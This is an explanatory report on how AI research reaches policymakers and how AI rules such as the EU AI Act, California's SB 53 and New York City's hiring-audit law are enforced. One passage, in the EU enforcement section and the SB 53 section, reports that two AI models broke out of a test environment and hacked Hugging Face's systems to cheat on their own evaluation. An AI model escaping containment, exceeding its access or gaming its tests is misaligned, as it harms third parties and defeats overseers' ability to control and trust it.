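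An earlier analysis, Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but substantive requests succeeded much less often. Agencies replied at length to comments on a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response. If they treat AI rules the same way, the legal sources that trade associations cite may draw long replies but lead to few changes.

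In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and measured the commission's responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment. By this measure, the commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to their colleagues, but it was more responsive to better comments. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes evidence matters more than power, although if Love's figures apply here, most such citations come without any change to the text.

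Even when a rule's text changes after a comment, the comment may not have caused the change. Suppose a draft rule requires hospitals to test a diagnostic system every year, a university submits a trial in which accuracy fell within months, and the final rule requires tests every quarter. The trial may have persuaded the agency, or officials may have doubted annual testing from the start. Research can also influence a rule without changing its text, by persuading an agency to keep a clause that companies want removed. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need internal drafts and interviews with the officials involved. The closest evidence the Washington team cites is a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The survey is useful evidence of what regulators like to receive, but it does not show how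 they used it.

Agencies sometimes skip the comment stage. Minovi (2025) counted about 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration, in *Access Denied*, a report from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists. The agencies had not invited comments on 182 of them. US law allows some exceptions, so some of these omissions may have been proper. But a study of comments can't detect any research that influenced those 182 rules.

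### Citations in policy documents

Public comments contain the evidence that outsiders send to government. To study the evidence that policy documents cite, many researchers use Overton, a searchable index of these documents launched in 2019. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of June 2025, Overton held 17.5 million documents from 2,534 sources, and that 7.7% of the documents contained at least one scholarly reference the researchers could confirm.

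This low percentage covers everything in the index, including routine government publications that have no reason to cite research. Governments produced 86% of the documents, intergovernmental organisations such as the OECD 8%, and think tanks 6%. Overton says government documents are the least likely to contain scholarly references. Because the index counts think tank reports as policy documents, a "policy citation" may mean only that one researcher cited another, with no official involved.

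Overton's coverage is weaker for documents from before 2009, and the share of documents with detectable references varies by country, language and subject. Its method of finding references is a particular problem for AI research. According to Murat and colleagues, Overton extracts likely references from the text and looks them up in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. arXiv, which hosts most AI preprints, registers its papers with a different body, so Overton probably misses many of them. Many reports from AI governance groups have no registry entry.

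Researchers using the Overton index found that the research cited in AI policy documents comes mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. In the public comments, by contrast, 42% of the research citations were to preprints. Governments may prefer established journals, but the same pattern would appear if officials cited many preprints and the index failed to recognise them.

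Counts of direct citations also miss research that reaches policymakers through an intermediary. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) used Overton to trace citations from one policy document to another between 1998 and 2021. Among the documents that US government bodies cited, think tanks were the largest source of those that cited at least one scientific publication, while those that cited none came mostly from other government bodies. A paper on auditing algorithms could therefore reach a Senate committee through a think tank report without appearing in the committee's own references.

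This indirect route has a political slant. Kim and colleagues found that congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more often under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more often under Republican control. The think tanks also mostly cited their own side. Documents that cited scientific research were less divided, especially if the research was highly cited, but this is only a correlation. Writers willing to read across the political divide may also cite more science.

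### Research that both parties cite

The two US parties rarely cite the same papers. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, 2025) compared the scientific references in about 49,000 congressional committee documents and 191,000 documents from ideological think tanks. Only 5–6% of the cited papers appeared on both sides. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues repeat the 5% figure, which makes the divide look larger than it is because many papers receive only one policy citation and so can't appear on both sides. When Furnas and colleagues shuffled the citations so that party played no role, the expected overlap was only 12–13%.

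The better comparison uses papers with at least two citations. In Congress, 31% of these were cited by both parties, compared with 59% expected by chance. For think tanks, the figures were 21% and 51%. The overlap is around half the expected level, which is still a large difference.

Part of the reason is that the parties ask different questions. Furnas and colleagues compare two think tank reports on the minimum wage. The left-leaning report cited research on how the minimum wage affects income distribution, while the right-leaning one cited almost exclusively research on employment. The reports cited 62 papers between them, and only one appeared in both. Even if both described their sources accurately, a legislator who read only one report would have missed much of the relevant research.

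The nearest evidence on AI comes from a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), which broke the results down by field. The overlap was about half the expected rate in economics and energy, but only 20–25% of that rate in computer science. This would be a bad sign for AI governance if it still held, but computer science covers far more than AI, and the data end before chatbots made AI a major subject in Congress. Bipartisan papers also tended to be older, which suggests that the overlap could grow as research on AI governance accumulates.

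### Supply and demand

Officials also publish requests for academic help, and comparing these with published papers gives some idea of whether relevant research exists. Wincott, Jaso Tamame and colleagues (2026), in *Overton Engage*, describe Overton's database of such requests, which includes consultations and government departments' lists of research interests. They used software to compare 5,059 British requests, on all subjects, with papers that UK universities had published since 2020. The software found at least one paper that it rated a close match for 97.3% of the requests.

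The software compares the wording of a request with the abstracts of papers from 161 institutions, and in a collection that large almost any request will resemble some abstract. A department that asks how AI tools affect the accuracy of benefit decisions might get a close match with a paper that proposes ethical principles for welfare algorithms. The paper would be on the right subject but wouldn't answer the department's question. The matches are therefore weak evidence that Britain has the research it needs and that the difficulty lies in getting it to officials.

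## What happens when researchers and officials work together

*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) concludes from two American case studies that researchers and officials need working relationships as well as simpler writing. They have to build these relationships on what Oduro and colleagues call "uneven terrain". Researchers are often told to "translate" their work, which usually means summarizing a paper briefly in plain language, but Oduro and colleagues argue that this advice misses most of the difficulty of getting officials to use it. The paper covers sociotechnical research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a technical study might measure how often a fraud-detection model is wrong, while a sociotechnical one might also examine whether caseworkers ever overrule it.

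In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Stanford computer scientist Bommasani (2025) similarly expects the "lay summaries" that now accompany some AI papers to do little for policymakers. Language models can write such summaries on demand, and a generic summary is no substitute for a brief that applies the evidence to a particular policy.

Suppose a state attorney general is deciding whether to sue a company over software that screens tenants. The office's lawyers can learn from a research summary that such software often rejects people by mistake. But they also need to know whether the finding holds for this product, which records to demand from the company, and whether the researcher would testify. They can get those answers only from a person, so they need to know whom to ask.

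### The consortium at NIST

The first case in *Troubling translation* is the AI Safety Institute Consortium. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, set it up to support the new US AI Safety Institute. In its original call for members, NIST asked organisations for expertise in areas such as AI metrology (the science of measuring AI systems), responsible AI and how people and AI work together. The members included companies, universities, civil society groups and, from the humanities, the Modern Language Association, which represents scholars of language and literature.

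The University of Pennsylvania sent Danaë Metaxa to the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium, whose planned work included guidelines for red teaming, capability evaluations, risk management and watermarking (Pappas, 2024, *Danaë Metaxa to Represent Penn in the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium*). Sociotechnical researchers were already worried about being sidelined. In its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), Data & Society, the research institute that employs three of the four researchers who wrote *Troubling translation*, urged NIST to preserve and expand the sociotechnical side of its risk management framework. It also wanted civil society and communities with a history of being harmed to help build any consensus on safety practices.

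NIST's AI consortium launched in February 2024 with more than 200 organisations and grew to more than 280. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The members may well have improved NIST's drafts, but outsiders can't trace any advice from a university to a guideline, so the size of the membership is not evidence that research reached policy.

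In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its emphasis to measurement, innovation and adoption, which includes promoting American AI. FedScoop describes this as part of the Trump administration's move away from "safety", but the goals seem to have changed more than the tasks. Of the six task groups, one writes early drafts of testing standards, which NIST then passes to the standards process led by the private sector. Another looks for gaps in evaluation methods, and a third supports a NIST programme that assesses AI's risks and impacts. A fourth, on chemical and biological security, is a group from the old consortium that NIST restarted. The other two work on documentation templates and on the weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis.

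NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies that they had largely stopped. An academic who joined in 2024 to work on red-teaming guidelines may have moved on to another project by the time the group meets again.

The membership terms in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026) are also more formal than those of most academic collaborations. Only organisations can join, and each must normally sign a research agreement. The agreement must name every contributor, even those who help informally or briefly, and a new team member must wait until NIST returns a signed amendment. Members may describe their involvement publicly only in a paragraph written by NIST. They must also send pieces for outside publication, such as op-eds, to NIST for review and clearance.

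Some of these terms are reasonable. Members can include companies with products to sell, and the prescribed paragraph makes clear that NIST doesn't endorse them. But the terms suit a company's legal department better than a university lab. A NIST official who has an unexpected question about bias can't simply bring a member university's doctoral student into the next meeting. The clearance rule is probably a bigger obstacle, since academics are supposed to publish what they think. A member who wanted to criticise the consortium's new direction in a newspaper would apparently have to show NIST the draft first.

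### A network outside government

The second case is the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of researchers and officials anchored by research institutions and closely tied to Data & Society. An early description from Data & Society listed ten participating research centres and a steering committee of seven academics and university staff. The collaborative aimed to build trusting relationships that would outlast any official's term or administration.

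The network has since grown to more than 500 people, according to Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*. It works with state attorneys general, governors' offices, agencies and legislators. Its staff match officials with experts, help governments respond quickly to policy developments, and organise meetings where members learn from one another. The steering committee now includes a serving official, San Francisco's chief digital services officer.

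NIST chooses the subjects its members work on, and their work could end up in official guidance that thousands of companies follow. The collaborative has no such authority, but an official can bring it a new problem, such as whether to buy a particular system, and speak to somebody who has studied similar ones. That is close to what the lawyers in the tenant-screening example need. The collaborative also depends less on who controls the federal government, because many of the officials work for states and cities.

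There is little evidence that the collaborative improves decisions. Its membership figure, like NIST's, measures participation, not effect. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US consumer finance regulator, says in a testimonial for Data & Society that the network gave better access to top researchers than anything else in more than ten years of government and technology regulation. Her account is useful because officials rarely give first-hand ones, but she sits on the collaborative's steering committee and co-wrote *Troubling translation*.

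The article is therefore partly an assessment of a project by people close to it. That has advantages, since insiders know which introductions came to nothing and why. But people who have spent years building a network are likely to conclude that relationships matter. An outside researcher could test this conclusion by interviewing officials who stopped taking part in the network or who solved a similar problem without it.

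Oduro and colleagues end by recommending existing government mechanisms for bringing researchers into policymaking, which they think many academics don't know about. The public comment process is one such mechanism, and it requires no relationship with officials. *Governing by Assignment*, a law review article, describes a much closer form of contact: temporary assignments to US federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which allows universities and others to lend their staff to the government. Agencies have turned to these assignments because they struggle to hire experts, particularly in science and technology. A researcher on assignment can learn what the agency is allowed to do, which questions its lawyers keep asking and when a decision is due, none of which is usually in the academic literature.

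Some contact is much lighter. The Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records a one-day meeting in September 2024, where academics and civil society leaders advised the institute's leadership and staff on subjects such as benchmarking and risk assessment. A session like this takes little time and can introduce people to each other. But the following year the new administration renamed the institute and changed its priorities, so some of the people who received the advice may no longer have been able to use it.

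Case studies like these can show how contact between researchers and officials fails, but not how often. They can reveal that a change of government stalled a project or that a contract prevented the right person from taking part, which citation counts don't record. But nobody has a list of all the attempts to bring AI researchers and officials together, and those that end after one unanswered email never get a name or a website. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to define a group in advance, such as every academic team that a US agency consulted on AI in 2027, and follow all of them, including those whose advice had no effect.

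### Reports written for many governments at once

A network of 500 people can't advise every ministry in the world. The main alternative is for a large group of scientists to write one report for all of them. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) suggested that exchanges between scientists could make international discussions of AI safety less political and bring in more countries. It added that the value of these exchanges would depend on whether the findings informed policymaking.

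The best-known attempt is the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit in Britain, and the first full edition appeared in 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, led a group of 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Bommasani, one of the report's listed authors, calls it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy.

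The writers could use sources that had not been peer reviewed. They judged a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it discussed its methods, limitations and opposing views. This makes sense in a field where so much research first appears as preprints, and it saves officials from judging those preprints themselves. It also requires readers to trust the writers' judgement.

The report mostly summarises research, but it also records points on which experts agree. For example, it found broad agreement that "open" models, which anyone can download and modify, should be assessed by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do by other means. Experts still disagree about how large that risk is, so the report can help a government frame its question about open models but does not answer it.

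Bommasani says 30 nations endorsed the report, but nominating an adviser commits a government to very little, as the Paris summit showed. In 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris had told the British summit that the American priority was to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris, governments had a long synthesis of the evidence on that subject, but Vice President J.D. Vance began by saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He wanted to talk about opportunity instead. The American position changed because the government had changed, and a better summary of the research would probably have made no difference.

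The second edition, published in 2026, found a few risk-management laws, according to CADE's summary, but the first edition can't be credited with all of them. The EU's AI Act, for example, was in force several months before the first full report. Stronger evidence of influence would be a rule written after 2025 whose drafters changed a definition or a testing requirement because of something in the report and said so in their published reasons.

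In August 2025, the UN General Assembly also established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members from a list that the Secretary-General recommends, and they serve in a personal capacity. They must produce a yearly summary report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. Since every UN member state has a vote in the Assembly, the panel has a broader political base than a report with advisers from 30 countries.

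The panel's findings reached the press in July 2026. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace of AI development* (Moon, 2026) describes AI as developing faster than policymakers can follow. The panel called AI "neither inherently good nor bad" and recommended better safeguards. Five months is too short to look for an effect on legislation, since the EU AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal into force. Early signs could appear sooner in guidance, which regulators can revise within months.

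### The proposal for a consensus process at NeurIPS

Bommasani thinks that even very good summaries of evidence are incomplete. An official who reads that some studies support a measure and others oppose it still doesn't know what experts conclude after weighing them all. Bommasani therefore distinguishes producing and synthesising evidence from forming a scientific consensus, which is general agreement among experts based on accumulated evidence. In 2025 Bommasani saw a "complete void" where a process for reaching consensus on AI policy should be, and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, fill it.

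The paper predates the UN panel and sets it aside in a footnote because the panel's function was unclear and President Trump's remarks at the UN had put its role in doubt. The panel has since produced a report, so "void" is now a less accurate description. But a yearly summary by 40 people is still different from a process open to thousands of researchers.

Bommasani argues for NeurIPS on the basis of its size and reputation. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. Researchers who reached a consensus there could plausibly claim to represent AI scientists, and officials would recognise the conference's name. The AI summits are too political for this purpose and too short for detailed scientific argument.

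For example, the conference might try to settle which evaluations meet the AI Act's "state of the art" requirement. Researchers could agree on which tests measure what they are supposed to and how much each one costs to run. If no test for a particular biological risk met the standard, that would also be useful to know.

The second example is how to decide which models a law should cover. President Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training, ten times the EU's figure. Some researchers defend such thresholds if lawmakers design them well. Others reject computing power as a poor guide to risk, and a third group would use it only alongside measures that are closer to the danger. Part of the disagreement comes from a trade-off, since regulators can measure training compute fairly reliably, while data on how people use a released model is a better guide to risk but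 harder to get. A structured discussion might produce options that lawmakers haven't considered, such as a threshold based on both computing power and test results, or one based on features of the company.

Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start with three inexpensive trials. A standing working group would discuss disputed questions throughout the year and report at the conference. A special track would invite papers that survey scientists' views or combine conflicting results. The conference could hold debates and survey researchers before and after them. This third trial would be the easiest to judge, because the surveys would show whether researchers' views had converged. Bommasani says NeurIPS should drop the idea if the trials go badly.

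The model for this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise while balancing regions, disciplines, institutions and gender. The authors discuss the evidence until they agree, without voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard phrases tied to numerical probabilities and may set out competing interpretations. After several rounds of outside review, governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

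That last step gives the IPCC much of its influence. Once governments have endorsed the summary, they are not supposed to reopen its findings in climate negotiations. None of the NeurIPS trials gives governments a comparable role. Leaving governments out of that step would protect researchers from the politics that Bommasani sees in the summits, but it would also leave governments free to ignore what the researchers agreed on.

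The IPCC is slow, too. It has produced six full reports in 37 years, about one every six years. On that schedule, a report on AI started in 2020 would have been finished in 2026, with an outline drawn up before chatbots became popular. NeurIPS meets every year and could move faster. But waiting for any kind of consensus makes the evidence dilemma worse, because officials may have to choose a threshold before researchers have agreed on one.

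Bommasani expects many NeurIPS researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of politics, and replies that NeurIPS already accepts work on AI policy and that its scope has always grown. The proposal is also limited to questions that depend heavily on scientific expertise, such as which evaluations to trust, and leaves aside whether governments should regulate AI at all. This limit helps, but it is hard to maintain. Once a law refers to an agreed list of evaluations, adding a test can cost a company money, and companies will lobby the people who write the list.

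Many of those people may also work for the companies. Bommasani acknowledges that many NeurIPS attendees come from industry, that the conference depends heavily on industry funding, and that the make-up of its leadership is a concern. Bommasani proposes managing these ties much as NeurIPS manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But an editor can replace a reviewer who has a conflict over one paper, whereas a compute threshold affects every large developer at once. If everyone with a financial interest withdrew, the working group would lose many of the people who know most about training large models, and if they all stayed, critics would have good reason to suspect regulatory capture. The group could at least publish its members' interests and report whether academics and company employees reached different conclusions.

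Researchers may also disagree too much for the process to work. Some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, as Bommasani notes, while others consider it an important but normal technology. According to the paper, climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and people with opposing views can still agree on what to measure. The agreement on marginal risk in the international report is an example. Such agreement helps research funders, who can pay for the measurements, more than it helps an official who has to decide this year.

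Critics of the IPCC have also argued that consensus reports can play down extreme outcomes, because experts find it easiest to agree on the most likely ones. Bommasani takes this concern seriously. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a NeurIPS statement limited to what nearly everyone accepts could give governments the least information about the possibilities that most worry some of them. The proposed surveys might partly make up for this by showing officials how many researchers take an extreme risk seriously, even when the field has no agreed view.

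## What experience governments have of applying AI rules

Few governments have long experience of applying rules written specifically for AI. As of December 2026, most of the main AI laws have been in force for less than a year or have not yet taken effect. Two sets of rules, one for US federal agencies and one for employers in New York City, have a longer record, and compliance with both looks patchy. Officials have far more experience of applying older, general laws to AI.

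An AI rule may have no visible results because it is too new, because officials or companies are not carrying it out, or because they are carrying it out but nobody has checked whether it helps. Critics of AI governance often treat these cases as the same, but a new rule needs time, a neglected one needs staff or stronger powers, and an unevaluated one needs data.

### The main duties and their dates

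The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that its bans on practices such as social scoring began in February 2025 and its duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026. Weeks before that date, the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The same law also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

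The United States has no comparable federal statute, so the main laws on frontier models come from the states. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares those of California, New York and Illinois, which all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

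South Korea's AI Basic Act, a broad statute like the EU's, took effect in January 2026. The government promised not to impose fines under it for at least a year.

| Duty | Start date | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 (bias audits of hiring tools) | July 2023 | In force for over three years |
| EU AI Act: original bans | 2 February 2025 | In force for 22 months |
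| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force for 16 months, with formal enforcement for the last four |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | In force for 11 months |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | In force for ten months, without fines |
| EU AI Act: telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | In force for four months |
| EU AI Act: bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force for three days |
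| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Still to come |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 (audits from 2028) | Still to come |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

Only three of these eleven duties have applied for more than a year, and one of those is a city ordinance. Governments have had even less practice than the start dates suggest, because some existing systems have more time to comply. Developers whose general-purpose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027, according to *The AI Act*, a guide to member states' responsibilities. Public authorities that already use high-risk systems have until August 2030.

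Governments can also replace a law before officials learn anything from applying it. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and then replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect, as *Between Niti and Nyaya* notes.

### Too new to judge: the EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's AI Office directly supervises the developers of general-purpose models. According to Christoph, the office can first demand documents. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine, including for withholding documents or access, is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

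The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. But the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after the Commission gained those powers. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports over 30 recipients. Mätzler, who has represented developers in the EU, found the office very cooperative before August, but says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it now assumes in its requests that developers have used the time to prepare their documentation. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

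In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called it the first documented case of its kind. The office now had a serious, specific incident to ask about. By October, a Euronews headline read *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

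So far, the AI Office has mostly asked questions. The nearest precedent for judging whether this is slow is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, which the Commission also enforces directly. Its main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months but, as Christoph notes, none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025. On that timetable, a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models is unlikely before 2028, so four months without one is very little evidence about the Commission's resolve.

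In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several advocacy groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office needs people with unusual skills to do this, and published figures for the size of its staff differ.

| Figure | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
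| 36 | Unit that evaluates the most capable models, July 2026 | Stan |
| Over 40 | AI safety unit | Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament |
| 71 | The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance | Politis |
| Over 140 | The whole AI Office | Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament |

The Commission's reply appears in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and the figure of 71 comes from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The gap between 36 and "over 40" may reflect a few new recruits or a different way of counting. The larger difference is between the whole office and its enforcement staff, who make up about half of it. With more than 30 developers to supervise, the office has 71 enforcement staff, or just over two per company, and they have other work too.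 The July amendment, for instance, gave the office sole charge of products such as chatbots when the same company makes both the product and the model behind it.

Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two units in 2027, which would bring the total to 111 if it can fill them all. Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for full enforcement of the Act, has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The group has an interest in a high figure, but Christoph also considers the office badly under-resourced for its mandate.

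Unlike the EU, Britain had no AI statute for its AI Security Institute to enforce in August 2025. The institute employed about 250 people at the time, around 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. They have probably learned more about testing models than anyone in Brussels, but they haven't had to decide whether a poor result breaks the law, or defend that decision in court.

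### Too new to judge: California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires less of developers and relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a response to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on AI risks with little evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The law lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, and gives public bodies the means to verify it. If that works, later laws can build on what the state has learned.

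Under the California law, large developers publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks. An analysis for the State Assembly describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the analysis, developers have to explain whether and how they manage such risks, but the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the state in writing. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can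 enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

The Hugging Face hack was an early test of SB 53, but the law did not cover it, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that breaks into another company's servers can do serious damage without injuring anyone. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the narrower approach a mistake.

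California's legislators had to guess which incidents would matter, and the first prominent one fell outside their definition of a reportable incident. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that found related gaps in California's rules and the EU's. Neither regime requires developers to report near misses or has a way to count related incidents together when each is too small to report. California could close some of these gaps with an amendment, and supporters of one can now point to a specific incident that the rules missed.

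Outsiders can't yet tell how well the rest of the system works. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027. Until then, the public has no official count of the reports the state has received. The summaries may also have to leave out a lot, because so few companies build frontier models that details could identify them.

### In force but not carried out: US federal agencies

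The best-known study of whether officials carry out AI rules dates from 2022. Lawrence, Cui and Ho, then at Stanford, examined three sets of federal rules: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They read the texts line by line and identified 45 requirements, such as publishing a plan or issuing guidance. They then searched public sources for evidence that the responsible agency had met each one.

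Lawrence, Cui and Ho could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements, or 17 at most. The true rate could be higher if agencies did work they didn't publish. But agencies had to publish documents to meet some of the requirements, and for these a missing document is much stronger evidence of noncompliance. The 2020 order required agencies to publish inventories of how they used AI. When the researchers checked, nearly half the agencies had not done so, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

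The inventories survived two changes of administration, but some other protections ended before officials could get used to them. As *Between Niti and Nyaya* recounts, a 2024 memorandum told agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI, let them opt out, and provide human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the right to opt out. Civil servants who had spent a year designing notices had to stop, and whatever they had learned about making notices clear may never reach another agency.

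The same paper found a similar pattern in North Carolina. The researchers interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and compared its rules with those of other states, using 49 documents from 19 states in all. North Carolina's agencies already had to keep track of the AI systems they ran and notify people whom AI might affect. But the framework containing the duty to notify states that it creates no enforceable right, so someone who isn't notified can't use it to make the agency comply.

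### In force but not carried out: New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. *Null Compliance (2024)* describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

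The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.42 ÷ 0.60, or 0.70. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

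*Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audits and notices and found 18 audits and 13 notices. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit may not need one. It might not use this kind of software. If it does, the law applies only when the tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. The city's rules define this narrowly, requiring the tool's output to be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a person's conclusion. An employer that gives the score the same weight as other factors can therefore legally decide that it needs no audit.

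As a result, outsiders can't calculate the compliance rate. The denominator should be the number of employers whose tools the law covers, and only the employers know enough to work that out. If all the other 373 employers were breaking the law, the rate would be just under 5%. If 50 of them were, it would be 18 out of 68, or about 26%. If none were, it would be 100%. The study's title refers to the fact that a null result can't show that anyone failed to comply.

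Employers' discretion also affects which audits are published. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but an employer that gets a bad result has good reasons to stop using the tool, or to reconsider whether the law covers it, before publishing anything. The published audits may therefore make these tools look fairer than they generally are.

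The city could go further than the students, because a regulator can ask an employer how it uses its software, but it seldom did. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city department responsible had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group. The auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, and one company might account for several instances. Even so, the results differ so much that the city probably found few problems because of how it checked.

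DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The main failings, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, were that the city handled complaints inconsistently, started few investigations on its own initiative, and reviewed employers' bias audits inadequately. Waiting for complaints suits this law particularly poorly, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, and an employer that breaks the duty to notify applicants is the least likely to receive a complaint. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, so enforcement in the law's fourth year may differ from that in its first two.

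New York City has a related problem with its own software. It relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The increase could mean agencies are reporting more honestly, or just using more AI.

### Missing authorities in the EU

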